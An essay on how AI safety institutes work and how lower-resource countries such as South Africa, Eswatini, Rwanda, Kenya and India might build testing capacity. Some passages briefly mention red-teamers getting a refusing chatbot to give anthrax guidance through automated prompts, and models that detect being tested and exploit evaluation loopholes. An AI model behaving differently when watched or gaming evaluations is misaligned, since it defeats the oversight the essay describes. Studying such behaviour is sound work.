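# Capacity-building and technology transfer as the mandate of AI safety institutes in lower-resource countries

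## What AI safety institutes do and what changes where resources are scarce

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises government about them, usually without any power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other rich countries followed within months. Governments with much less money and far fewer AI specialists have since done the same or are considering it. Most of the AI systems people use in these countries come from abroad, so an institute there has to judge products it did not help make, often with staff who have never tested such systems. It has to acquire the expertise to do what the British or American institute does, and much of that expertise is in other countries' institutes, universities and companies. This is the argument for making local training and the transfer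 of tools and know-how from abroad a main part of such an institute's mandate.

### The first institutes

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak remembers that the pace of their own technology surprised even them. He argued for a public body because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce that April. It renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak announced the institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024.

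*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together. They are part of government, do technical work, deal only with the safety of advanced AI, and have no power to regulate. Other related bodies fit this description less well. The European Union's AI Office evaluates models but also enforces the EU's AI law, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre.

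In the Bletchley Declaration, governments placed the gravest risks of AI at the "frontier", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as concerns. Only a few companies in a few countries make such models. A health ministry in a poor country may care more about whether an ordinary chatbot gives sound advice in the local language. Some critics had complained that the first institutes were too specialised and might neglect issues such as fairness and bias. Araujo and colleagues thought that a later wave of institutes, with more weight on the benefits of AI, could appeal to developing countries. They pointed to India, where the discussion focused on health, education and agriculture.

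### Evaluation, research, standards and exchange

The institutes' central work is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. One common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent one, DualChem, which the American institute developed with the testing company Scale AI. It has 600 expert-curated chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale put them to roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best about two thirds of the time. More troublingly, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases.

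The other common form is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. At the British institute, The New York Times watched four specialists ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault.

Safety institutes also research questions that no single test can settle. In 2025 the British institute published a study finding that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. The institute is also studying whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which would undermine the tests.

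Work on standards aims to make different testers' results comparable. In July 2026 the international group of institutes completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers fairly basic practices, most of which a new institute could use immediately: deciding what a test is for before choosing a benchmark, keeping settings and scoring rules the same between runs, getting the best performance a model is capable of, and keeping proper logs.

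Exchanging information can be as simple as a visit. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre in 2026. Institutes limit what they share, though. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as test data on chemical weapons or the details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. Scale withholds the DualChem data for a different reason: models learn the content of widely distributed tests and then score better than they should. This is a problem for countries that hope to import tests, because the tests that are easiest to obtain may become poor measures over time.

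### What the model takes for granted

All this work requires specialist staff, compute (the processing power needed to run and test AI models), a steady budget and developers willing to open their systems to inspection. Britain is unusually well supplied with all four. Its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times puts the whole workforce at roughly 100, so the exact number is uncertain. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

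Even so, the institute has trouble recruiting. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. Even that salary is probably above the public pay scale of most lower-resource countries, meaning countries with few AI specialists, little computing power or little public money for testing AI.

The American institute has a small budget but a good deal of other support. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two years earlier, Araujo and colleagues recorded the same sum and a staff of around a dozen. The institute is part of a long-established government laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study from the Washington think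 tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that by late 2024 the institute had a consortium of over 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Its director at the time said that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. A government with the same $10 million but no such laboratory and no large AI developers in the country would find this model harder to copy.

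Access to unreleased models may be the hardest thing to reproduce, because an institute without regulatory powers has to ask developers for it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Canada, France, Japan and Singapore, all rich countries, did not receive it. An institute without early access can test a closed model after release through the developer's online service (API access), or it can test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Neither route allows it to find faults in a closed model before the public encounters them.

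It is also unclear how much access even the British institute has, because two accounts are hard to reconcile. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers get no information about how companies train their top models, whereas the institute claims privileged access to the companies' "development approaches".

Access also depends partly on reputation. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, reports that some developers said they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it started early. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests a vicious circle for new institutes, which need access to improve but must already do good work to get it.

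### New names, new emphasis

The two founding institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the UK's institute would become the AI Security Institute. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* describes a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

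The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), which probably explains the new name. The institute's parent agency had already renamed the consortium in May 2026. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI.

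For countries that rely on other countries' institutes, changes in what those institutes do matter more than changes in their names. By November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and ABC News reported that its officials had been told to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute its findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it more money. The British institute still publishes, but it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. A small country that had planned to use the big institutes' published results and spend its own money elsewhere would have stopped receiving new American results in mid-2026, without being consulted.

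### The International Network

The formal channel between institutes is a group of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding statement covers coordinating research, sharing resources and developing evaluations together, and members have since run joint tests.

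Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and looked like candidates, but in September 2024 the American government named Kenya as the last of the initial members. Countries could join without a finished institute. CSIS read the inclusion of Kenya, France and Australia as a sign that more institutes were on the way. It also warned that cooperation takes staff time and possibly money from every partner, which is a heavier burden for an office of five people than for one of a hundred. India is not a member, though The New York Times counts it among the countries that have formed an institute.

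The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* is dated 9 December, while MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the statement to 8 December. The change followed a meeting in San Diego the week before, at which Britain also became coordinator. The membership was the same when the group met again in Seoul in July 2026, so Africa, with more than fifty countries, still had only one seat in the one regular forum where institutes compare their methods.

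### Capacity-building and technology transfer

A newcomer might hope to get two things from such contacts, capacity-building and technology transfer. Capacity-building means creating a lasting local ability to do a task, through people, organisations, tools and routines. In AI testing, it might mean training a local team to write, run and score a test of every important new model, and giving that team posts and a budget so that the work continues after the trainers leave. Technology transfer means passing tools, knowledge, equipment or access to others who can then use and change them unaided. For example, the British institute releases its testing software, Inspect, as open source, so an institute elsewhere can add questions in its own languages and run them without asking the British institute for permission or help.

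Inspect is free to download, but using it unaided requires the ability to program, to pay for time on the models, and to tell a real failure from a badly phrased question. Scholars of innovation use the term absorptive capacity for an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge, which depends on what it already knows. Differences in this capacity explain why the same assistance can help one institute a great deal and another hardly at all.

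DualChem shows that even in the richest country it can be hard to tell whether a project builds capacity or only supplies a tool. The American centre chose the subject and worked on the benchmark with Scale, which hopes the project is a first step in building up the government's own ability to evaluate AI. But when Scale's head of policy spoke of repeating the exercise in other fields, the tests were to be built by Scale. The project built capacity if the centre's own staff could write the next benchmark; otherwise, the centre has a useful test but depends on a supplier for more. The same check applies to any training course or donated tool in a lower-resource country, where the supplier will more often be foreign.

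### Using, building and judging AI

"AI capacity" can mean at least three easily confused abilities. A country has the capacity to use AI if, for example, its clinics can use a chatbot to answer patients' questions. It has the capacity to build AI if its companies or universities can train a model or substantially rework an existing one. AI safety institutes exist to supply the third capacity, judging AI, which means being able to find out whether that chatbot gives dangerous advice, how often, and to whom.

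These abilities draw on some of the same people and machines, but a country can have one without another. Many countries use AI that they cannot judge, and rely on the developer's word for its safety. Judging AI does not seem to require building it at the frontier either. Britain is less celebrated than the United States for its frontier technology, yet it has the larger and better-funded institute, which has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. But the British institute hired many of its people from the companies that build the models, and experience of building clearly helps. A country can do without a frontier developer if it can recruit some people who have worked for one, which few lower-resource countries can do today.

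One argument for testing AI is that testing speeds up its use. CSIS compares safety work to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster than they would otherwise dare. A government that wants AI in its schools and hospitals may find this more persuasive than warnings about bioweapons. But where a country has only a few dozen people able to test a model, each one who does so is not building a crop-disease tool or teaching the next class of students.

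That makes the choice of what to test more important than it is in London. The French institute's published advice on working with limited resources is to start by asking what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The institute recommends running light tests first, and deeper ones only where the light ones give a signal. By that rule, a small institute would have little reason to repeat the British work on network attacks, but good reason to test the system its own health ministry is about to buy, in the languages local patients speak, because nobody else is likely to run that test.

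How much of this work a country can do depends on how scarce its resources are. "Lower-resource" is a matter of degree, since even the British institute is short of money compared with what AI companies pay. Countries also lack different resources. One may have capable programmers but no compute, while another may have a donor's money but nobody to hire.

India and Eswatini could both count as lower-resource compared with Britain, but their resources differ greatly. India has more than 1.4 billion people, a large software industry, and far more compute and AI talent than Eswatini, which has about 1.2 million people. India could realistically spread testing across a dozen university laboratories, while Eswatini would first have to find or train the people for a single team, or arrange to share an institute with its neighbours.

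## What national mandates ask for

On 27 October 2026, Eswatini's national standards authority launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence, which plans to train its own staff first and add a testing laboratory later. South Africa proposed a National AI Safety Institute as part of a policy in April 2026, but sixteen days later the minister announced that he was withdrawing the whole policy. Rwanda is setting up an AI agency whose many duties include safety. Kenya has a seat in the International Network of institutes, though it may not have an institute of its own.

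A useful mandate specifies a public body's tasks, who pays for them, who does the work and what the body can require of others. A rich country can settle the last three later, but where AI specialists and public money are scarce, a task with nobody assigned to it will probably not get done. In all four cases, the mandate is much clearer about tasks than about funding, staff and powers.

### South Africa's withdrawn proposal

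South Africa produced the most detailed text, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The 86-page draft appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April, after cabinet approved it for public comment. The department called it a work in progress and deliberately left many proposals vague so that companies and experts could help define them later.

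The department wanted seven new bodies: the safety institute, a national AI office to coordinate policy, an ethics board, a regulatory authority, an ombudsperson for people who want to challenge an AI decision, a fund to compensate people harmed by AI, and a centre to monitor public services. India, by comparison, has one institute that spreads its work among partner organisations.

The safety institute would have advanced "the science of AI safety" alongside similar bodies abroad, written and distributed guidelines and playbooks, and developed safety standards with international help. The passages that set out these tasks don't specify a budget or staff numbers, assign the institute any training work, or give it power to demand access to an AI system. By contrast, the department suggested that the ethics board could be a non-profit company with some public funding.

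The lack of a training task is odd because capacity and talent development is the first of the draft's six "pillars". The department proposed AI lessons from primary school onwards, research fellowships, international exchanges and schemes to bring home the knowledge of South Africans abroad. It wanted an existing body, the AI Institute of South Africa, to lead the spread of skills, and promised to review that body's mandate and make sure it had enough money. It gave technology transfer to the Technology Innovation Agency, which helps startups commercialise inventions. It expected regulators to build their own expertise. The department also wanted to specify how competent the people overseeing high-stakes AI should be, but it did not make the safety institute responsible for teaching them.

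The department also proposed that most testing be done outside the safety institute. The regulatory authority would have audited AI systems, checked them for fairness and issued certificates. The department also called for an "independent oversight body" to certify high-stakes applications, but it is unclear whether this meant the same authority. The safety institute would therefore have mainly done research and issued guidance, which is less than most existing institutes do.

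This division has some merit, because a supplier can ignore faults found by an institute without legal powers, whereas a regulator can refuse a certificate. But it is hard to write a good playbook for testing a chatbot in isiZulu without having tested one. The arrangement would have worked only if the institute's playbook writers and the regulator's auditors had worked closely together, or had been the same people.

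The department's proposals for local adaptation were also not tied to the institute. It proposed African datasets, research on language models for neglected African languages, and AI translation among South Africa's 12 official languages. It also wanted foreign AI providers to meet local standards of accountability. One line in the chapter on safety and security calls for the capacity to research risks specific to South Africa and the continent, but does not specify who should do this. A redraft could assign that research to the institute with a small change in wording, giving it a purpose that no foreign body is likely to serve.

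South Africa's draft policy scheduled the government to finalise the policy in 2025/26, design the institutions and secure their funding in 2026/27, and carry out the rest in 2027/28. The country's financial year ends in March, so the first of these years was already over when the draft appeared. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' list of what it wanted to fund included data centres, supercomputing, startups, research grants and tax breaks, but not safety testing.

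### How the draft fell

ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the news outlet News24 found that several academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing the draft because of these citations. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality control.

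SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported cabinet's agreement on 5 June to withdraw South Africa's draft AI policy, and a gazette notice dated 12 June formally withdrew the entire draft. According to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026), the redraft is due before cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised, and the public will be able to comment only after that. If the new version again puts funding after approval, an institute is unlikely to have any money before 2028.

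In November 2026, officials redrafting South Africa's AI policy told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief MPs on it (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). MPs are now considering a dedicated AI act, which might suit a safety institute better because an act, unlike a policy document, can create legal powers.

The bad reference list shows what kind of capacity was missing, though it would be unfair to judge a country's abilities by one such mistake. Checking a citation requires no computing power or AI expertise, only a rule that somebody has to do it before publication. Much of the early value of a safety institute in a lower-resource country could come from writing down routines like this for every ministry that uses a chatbot. The guidelines and playbooks proposed in the draft were a sensible idea, and a playbook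 could have helped prevent the draft's own citation errors.

### Eswatini's centre

Eswatini's plan is far smaller, but it has launched a centre, which the Eswatini Standards Authority (ESWASA) runs with an outside partner, AICE Africa. According to allAfrica (2026), ESWASA provides leadership, knowledge of standards and coordination within the country, while AICE Africa provides expertise in AI governance, technical work, programme development and "skills transfer". AICE Africa's chief executive, John Kamara, wants Africa to rely less on outside institutions to evaluate the AI it uses.

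The partners plan to train standards officers, auditors, regulators and technical staff, with support from universities and training institutions. These people already inspect products or organisations for a living. Teaching an experienced auditor about AI is probably quicker than finding an AI researcher who will accept a public salary in Mbabane, and the auditor already has a post to return to after the course.

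However, the centre will begin with the authority's internal operations. The partners are developing EswasaOne, a platform with a conversational interface that will bring together standards information, the handling of certifications and inspections, and general management. Using AI in this project may teach staff a good deal about how such systems go wrong, but the work could also occupy a small organisation for a long time before anyone tests another organisation's product.

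The centre plans to draw on two international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. Both concern the organisation more than the AI model. An auditor might confirm that a hospital has put someone in charge of its chatbot, assessed the risks and kept a record of complaints, without testing the chatbot itself. This work is useful and a small team can learn it fairly quickly, but a well-run hospital can still buy a chatbot that gives bad advice in siSwati.

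The proposed laboratory is meant to fill this gap by assessing AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions. The allAfrica account of the launch mentions no budget, staff numbers or opening date for the laboratory.

The partners will explore certification, but they say it depends on validated assessment methods, qualified people and suitable accreditation, meaning that an outside body has confirmed the certifier's competence. These conditions would be worth writing into any mandate, because a certificate based on an unproven test can do harm by leading a clinic to trust a system more than it would with no certificate.

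The arrangement with AICE Africa will have transferred skills if the authority's own auditors can design and run an assessment by the time the partner leaves. If AICE Africa is still doing the technical part, Eswatini will rely on a closer institution instead of distant ones, which may be an improvement but is not what Kamara describes. The partners plan a summit in Mbabane in July 2027. By then it should be clear how many people they have trained and whether the laboratory has any money.

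### Rwanda's agency

Rwanda's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the agency is the country's first institution devoted to AI and will "accelerate" AI development, adoption, investment and governance. President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials to lead it on 27 October, and in late 2026 it was still too new to have results.

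The agency's mandate is very wide. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) lists government transformation, research, skills, AI ethics and safety, industry development, commercialisation and international partnerships. The agency is also supposed to improve access to data and computing power. "AI ethics and safety" could mean anything from a testing team to a short statement of principles. The new officials are responsible for operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships. None of their titles mentions safety or testing, though the agency may well appoint more people.

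Rwanda has put skills first for some time. In *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), an opinion piece on allAfrica, Moses Mugisha estimates that the 2023 national AI policy devoted about 70 per cent of its substantive content to skills development, which he considers deliberate. One of the policy's principles is "explicability", and regulators can hardly insist that a company explain its system if they would not understand the explanation. This is a good argument for training before regulation, but general training in AI does not necessarily produce people who can test it, because a course on building crop-disease apps covers different material from a course on finding their faults.

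The money that allAfrica reports is for a different programme, the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which has about 25 billion Rwandan francs from partners such as the Gates Foundation. The hub supports AI tools for health, education and agriculture, including one to help diagnose problems in pregnancy and another to forecast demand for medical supplies. It gives Rwanda a steady supply of local systems to test, which many new institutes lack. It is still unclear whether anyone will have the money and independence to test them.

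South Africa, Eswatini and Rwanda distribute the main functions of a safety institute as follows:

| Body | Stage | Training | Testing | Local adaptation | Standards | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa: National AI Safety Institute | Proposed, then withdrawn | Left to other bodies | Mostly left to a regulator | Not assigned to it | Yes | Guidelines and playbooks |
| Eswatini: AI Safety and Standards Centre | Launched October 2026 | Planned, for auditors, regulators and others | Laboratory proposed | Proposed, through the laboratory | Yes, using international standards | Help with adopting AI |
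| Rwanda: National AI Agency | Approved June 2026, first leaders appointed | General AI skills | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Coordinates AI projects |

### Kenya's seat in the network

Kenya joined the International Network, and Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented the country at the first meeting in San Francisco, according to Mabonga in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Delegates spent two days on technical questions such as fake content, the testing of general-purpose models and the risks of advanced systems. Two years later, it is still unclear whether Kenya has a dedicated institute.

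Kenya's AI policy, which might create an AI safety institute, is unfinished. In September 2026 Emmanuel Kata, an official at the government's ICT Security Directorate, said it was at the stage of "draft validation". *Kenya moves towards AI policy* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reported that the public will have a say once the responsible officials have approved the text. Kata spoke at a meeting at Daystar University on the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review of general-purpose AI. The British High Commissioner pointed there to Britain's partnership with Kenya on AI safety.

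Kenya has been more active in diplomacy. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported Thigo's view that talks on AI safety had gained momentum after a session between President William Ruto and President Emmanuel Macron of France. A week later, Kenya signed a joint declaration with the AI developer Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications. Whitehead (2026) noted in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that Anthropic had named Kenya in a report on threats only days before.

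Appointing an envoy is a cheap way to start, and it can get a country into meetings where larger institutes compare methods, years before a ministry could build a laboratory. But without a team at home that can run the tests the envoy learns about, the country gains contacts and information from the network but little lasting ability to test AI. A modest next step for Kenya could be to create a few permanent posts for staff who would take part in the network's joint tests and teach the methods to others.

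### Promoting AI and judging it

Eswatini's centre and Rwanda's agency both help people adopt AI and have some responsibility for its safety. A small country has good reasons to combine the two roles. The same few specialists may have to do both jobs anyway. A body that promotes AI also hears early what ministries intend to buy, so it can ask for a test before they sign the contract, while a separate tester might not hear about the system until the news is public.

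Governments also have a legitimate interest in speeding up AI adoption. According to Kimaiyo's summary of the International AI Safety Report, more than half the population uses AI in some regions, while adoption across Africa, Asia and Latin America remains below 10 per cent. An official may reasonably conclude that people are missing out on useful tools, and that a body which only points out dangers would make this worse.

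The difficulty comes when a test first finds a serious fault. Suppose Rwanda's agency backs a tool for detecting problems in pregnancy, and its testers find that the tool misses danger signs when a nurse types in Kinyarwanda. Publishing this would delay a prominent project, disappoint a donor and count against the agency's own record on adoption. Managers could play down the finding without lying, by asking for another round of tests, calling the fault minor, or fixing it without warning the clinics that already use the tool.

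Officials' previous jobs can add to the pressure. Olivier Twagirayezu, the new operations chief of Rwanda's agency, previously directed the AI Scaling Hub, allAfrica reports. He must know the projects well, which would help in finding their weaknesses. But if testing falls under operations, he could oversee judgments on products that his former programme supported. Such conflicts will be common in a country with few experienced people, and a rule excluding everyone with a past interest might leave nobody to do the work.

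South Africa's draft instead separated the functions. One agency would have helped startups, a regulator would have audited AI systems, and the safety institute would have written guidance. But seven new bodies would have had to recruit from the same limited pool of experts. The department seems to have seen this problem, because it allowed some of the bodies to be housed in the national AI office. That would have saved money, but it could also have brought back the conflict of interest by putting the safety institute inside the office that coordinates the country's use of AI.

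Rich countries don't offer a model free of this conflict either, since the consortium around the American institute now promotes the use of American AI. Agreements with developers can create a milder form of the conflict. Kenya may gain technical help or access from its declaration with Anthropic, but a government that hopes for further cooperation from a company may hesitate to publish embarrassing test results for that company's model.

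Whether one body can both promote AI and test it depends on who will rely on the result. A ministry that asks for a test before buying a system wants to know the truth, and a promoter's own testers can serve it well. But patients and customers have to trust a certificate without having seen the test, so accreditation rules generally keep certifiers from advising the organisations they certify. Eswatini's centre also plans to help businesses adopt AI, so if it goes ahead with certification, it would have to separate the two services or leave one to another organisation.

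Splitting testing and adoption between two institutions is probably too expensive for most lower-resource countries, but a mandate of a few pages could include cheaper protections. The head of testing could report to a board or to parliament instead of the person in charge of adoption. Testers could have their own budget line and a duty to publish all results, including bad ones, by a fixed date. The mandate could also bar staff from testing projects they have worked on. Neither allAfrica's account of the Rwandan mandate nor the account of the Eswatini centre mentions such rules, but both bodies are new enough to adopt them before they have any unfavourable test results to publish.

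### Which risks come first

A small institute also has to choose which risks to work on. South Africa's draft concentrates on already observable harms: biased decisions, deepfakes, misinformation, systems that manipulate children, and the loss of control over citizens' data. Eswatini's proposed laboratory would study how AI systems perform in African languages and conditions. The first AI safety institutes, by contrast, put much of their effort into severe risks from frontier models.

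The main argument for starting with local harms is that few others will test for them, while several well-funded institutes and the developers already test frontier models. Local tests are also cheaper and don't require early access to unreleased models. Kenya's seat in the International Network did not give it early access to Anthropic's Mythos.

Cecil Abungu and colleagues disagreed in a 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, arguing that capacity-building in these countries should also prepare for severe risks from frontier models. An obvious reason is that such risks cross borders. A criminal group using a frontier model to attack computer networks can choose targets anywhere, and a hospital with one overworked IT technician is an easier target than a large bank. According to Kimaiyo, the International AI Safety Report found that criminals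 and state-linked groups increasingly use AI in cyber operations.

Relying on the large institutes for warnings is also risky, since they do not share all their findings. A government with nobody who can follow the subject may not receive a warning, or may not know what to do with it. It will also have little to contribute when other countries negotiate rules for frontier AI that affect its people.

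The two kinds of risk overlap more in practice than the argument suggests. The International AI Safety Report also found that models are becoming able to tell a test from real use and can exploit loopholes in evaluations. This could matter as much to a tester in Kigali who wants to know whether a health chatbot will serve real patients as well as it served invented ones as it does to the detection of dangerous abilities, where people usually discuss it. An institute that ignored frontier research altogether would miss findings that are relevant to its everyday work.

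The disagreement is therefore largely about how to use staff time. A serious programme on biological weapons would occupy everyone at a five-person institute and still be worse than the British one. It makes more sense for most of the staff to test the systems local people use, while one person follows the research on severe risks, keeps in touch with larger institutes and makes sure hospitals, banks and power companies hear about new threats. The less the larger institutes share, the more time the work on severe risks would take.

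A mandate should name that duty, or daily work will displace it. South Africa's draft had a possible starting point in its chapter on research and innovation, where the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies acknowledged that some highly capable models present "unpredictable risks" and require different regulatory thresholds. The department did not connect this to the safety institute, the obvious body to advise on those thresholds.

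Some tests would serve both purposes. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into a computer network, but most of the specialists who check these refusals work in English and a few other major languages. A tester in Nairobi or Mbabane could check whether the refusals hold in Swahili or siSwati. The results would help protect people nearby, and a larger institute might value them enough to offer training or access in return.

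## Partnerships with universities and companies

A small institute can take on more work than its staff could manage if universities and companies do most of it. India chose this arrangement for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced in January 2025. In its hub-and-spoke model, a central office sets the agenda, and partner organisations do the research, write the software and run the tests.

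Official accounts differ on whether India's AI Safety Institute exists yet. In May 2025 IndiaAI, the division of the IT ministry that runs the government's five-year AI programme, wrote that it "has been established". But in February 2026 an official explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), listed it among the bodies that the guidelines recommend establishing. A month later New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as already at work. In October Sudeep Shrivastava, the programme's chief operating officer, still spoke of its formal constitution as a future step, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Officials are probably running safety projects in the institute's name but have not yet formally founded it.

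### From the call for partners to the work

While planning the institute, the government consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about its scope and how it should work, according to an official answer to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners, and later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. Universities, research institutes, government agencies, companies and start-ups could apply, alone or jointly.

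The eligibility rules favour Indian organisations that already have equipment. According to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants, an applicant company must be at least 51 per cent owned by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin and cannot be a subsidiary of a foreign corporation. A university needs relevant publications and a working laboratory with servers and project staff. A small college with excellent linguists but no servers could probably take part only by joining a better-equipped applicant.

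Each partner then sets up a cell, a team that works for the institute but is based at the partner organisation. Kumar reports in *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* that the cell's leader must have more than ten years' AI experience. The cell also needs at least three technical staff, one of whom works at the ministry in New Delhi. This posting is a good way to staff a small hub, since ten partners would give it ten extra people.

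The hub assigns work to each cell based on the partner's expertise, the areas the partner offered to work in, the cell's make-up and the institute's own work plan. These areas range from legal frameworks and data standards to red-teaming and training. IndiaAI expects to change the assignments as needs change, so a cell that starts by writing guidelines on deepfakes could later test chatbots. It is unclear whether any cell had started work by October 2026.

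### Who pays, who checks and who owns the result

Kumar reports that partners must cover at least half the cost of their projects, which stretches a very small budget. According to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report to India's parliament, the government allocated ₹20.46 crore over five years to "Safe & Trusted AI", the part of the programme that includes the institute. That is a little over $2 million, or about 0.2 per cent of the programme's budget, and less than the British institute spends in two weeks. The government allocated five times as much to the programme's overheads and contingencies.

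Besides recruiting partners, IndiaAI funds individual safety projects through separate calls for proposals. One of these, the *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, is for tools that test how AI systems cope with cyber-attacks, corrupted data or sudden surges in use. A team can receive at most ₹1 crore (a little over $100,000) for one year. It cannot spend the money on computers, and IndiaAI provides no compute, although the wider programme subsidises compute for 237 other projects. At ₹1 crore each, the five-year safety budget would pay for about 20 projects and leave almost nothing for the hub.

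A committee of experts from several disciplines judges each proposal on its method, its budget, how well its data reflect the people who will use the system, and whether it has a realistic plan for getting the tool adopted. Selected teams then report on their progress at least every six months and submit audited accounts every year. Officials can use these reports to check whether a team is on schedule and has spent its money properly. But to find out whether a deepfake detector works, someone outside the team would have to test it on videos the team has never seen, and the call does not provide for that.

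The team's institution owns what the team makes. Government bodies can get a free licence for non-commercial use, and IndiaAI can take over ownership without compensation if it considers this in the interest of national sovereignty. The institution must report patents and other intellectual property every year until five years after the project ends, but it has no duty to keep the software working during those years. The team has to return unspent money, so it cannot save part of the grant for repairs.

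### What the 13 projects have produced

India selected eight projects from its first call and five from its second, which drew more than 400 proposals. Both calls opened before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so the 13 projects are the record of an ordinary research grant programme that the institute inherited.

One of the original eight projects is a tool for certifying that an AI system is fair. The Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi is developing it with the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body. According to the Press Information Bureau, the process is to assess the risk of bias, decide how to measure it, and test for it. For a system that scores loan applications, an assessor might identify which groups could lose out, choose a measure such as the gap in approval rates between women and men with similar incomes, and then run matched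 applications through the system. The standards body is a partner in three of the eight projects. Because it has permanent staff and a reason to use the tools, its involvement may help the results outlast the grants.

Another project, from the second call, concerns gender bias in language models that advise farmers. The research group Digital Futures Lab and Karya, which pays people in India to produce language data, plan to create a benchmark that anyone can use. Such a benchmark might test whether a chatbot gives women and men the same advice about crop loans, or whether it assumes that a woman's husband owns the land.

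The third example, Anvil, is a tool for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The company Globals ITES is building it with the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Dharwad. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists Anvil among the five winners of the second call, along with three projects on detecting deepfakes.

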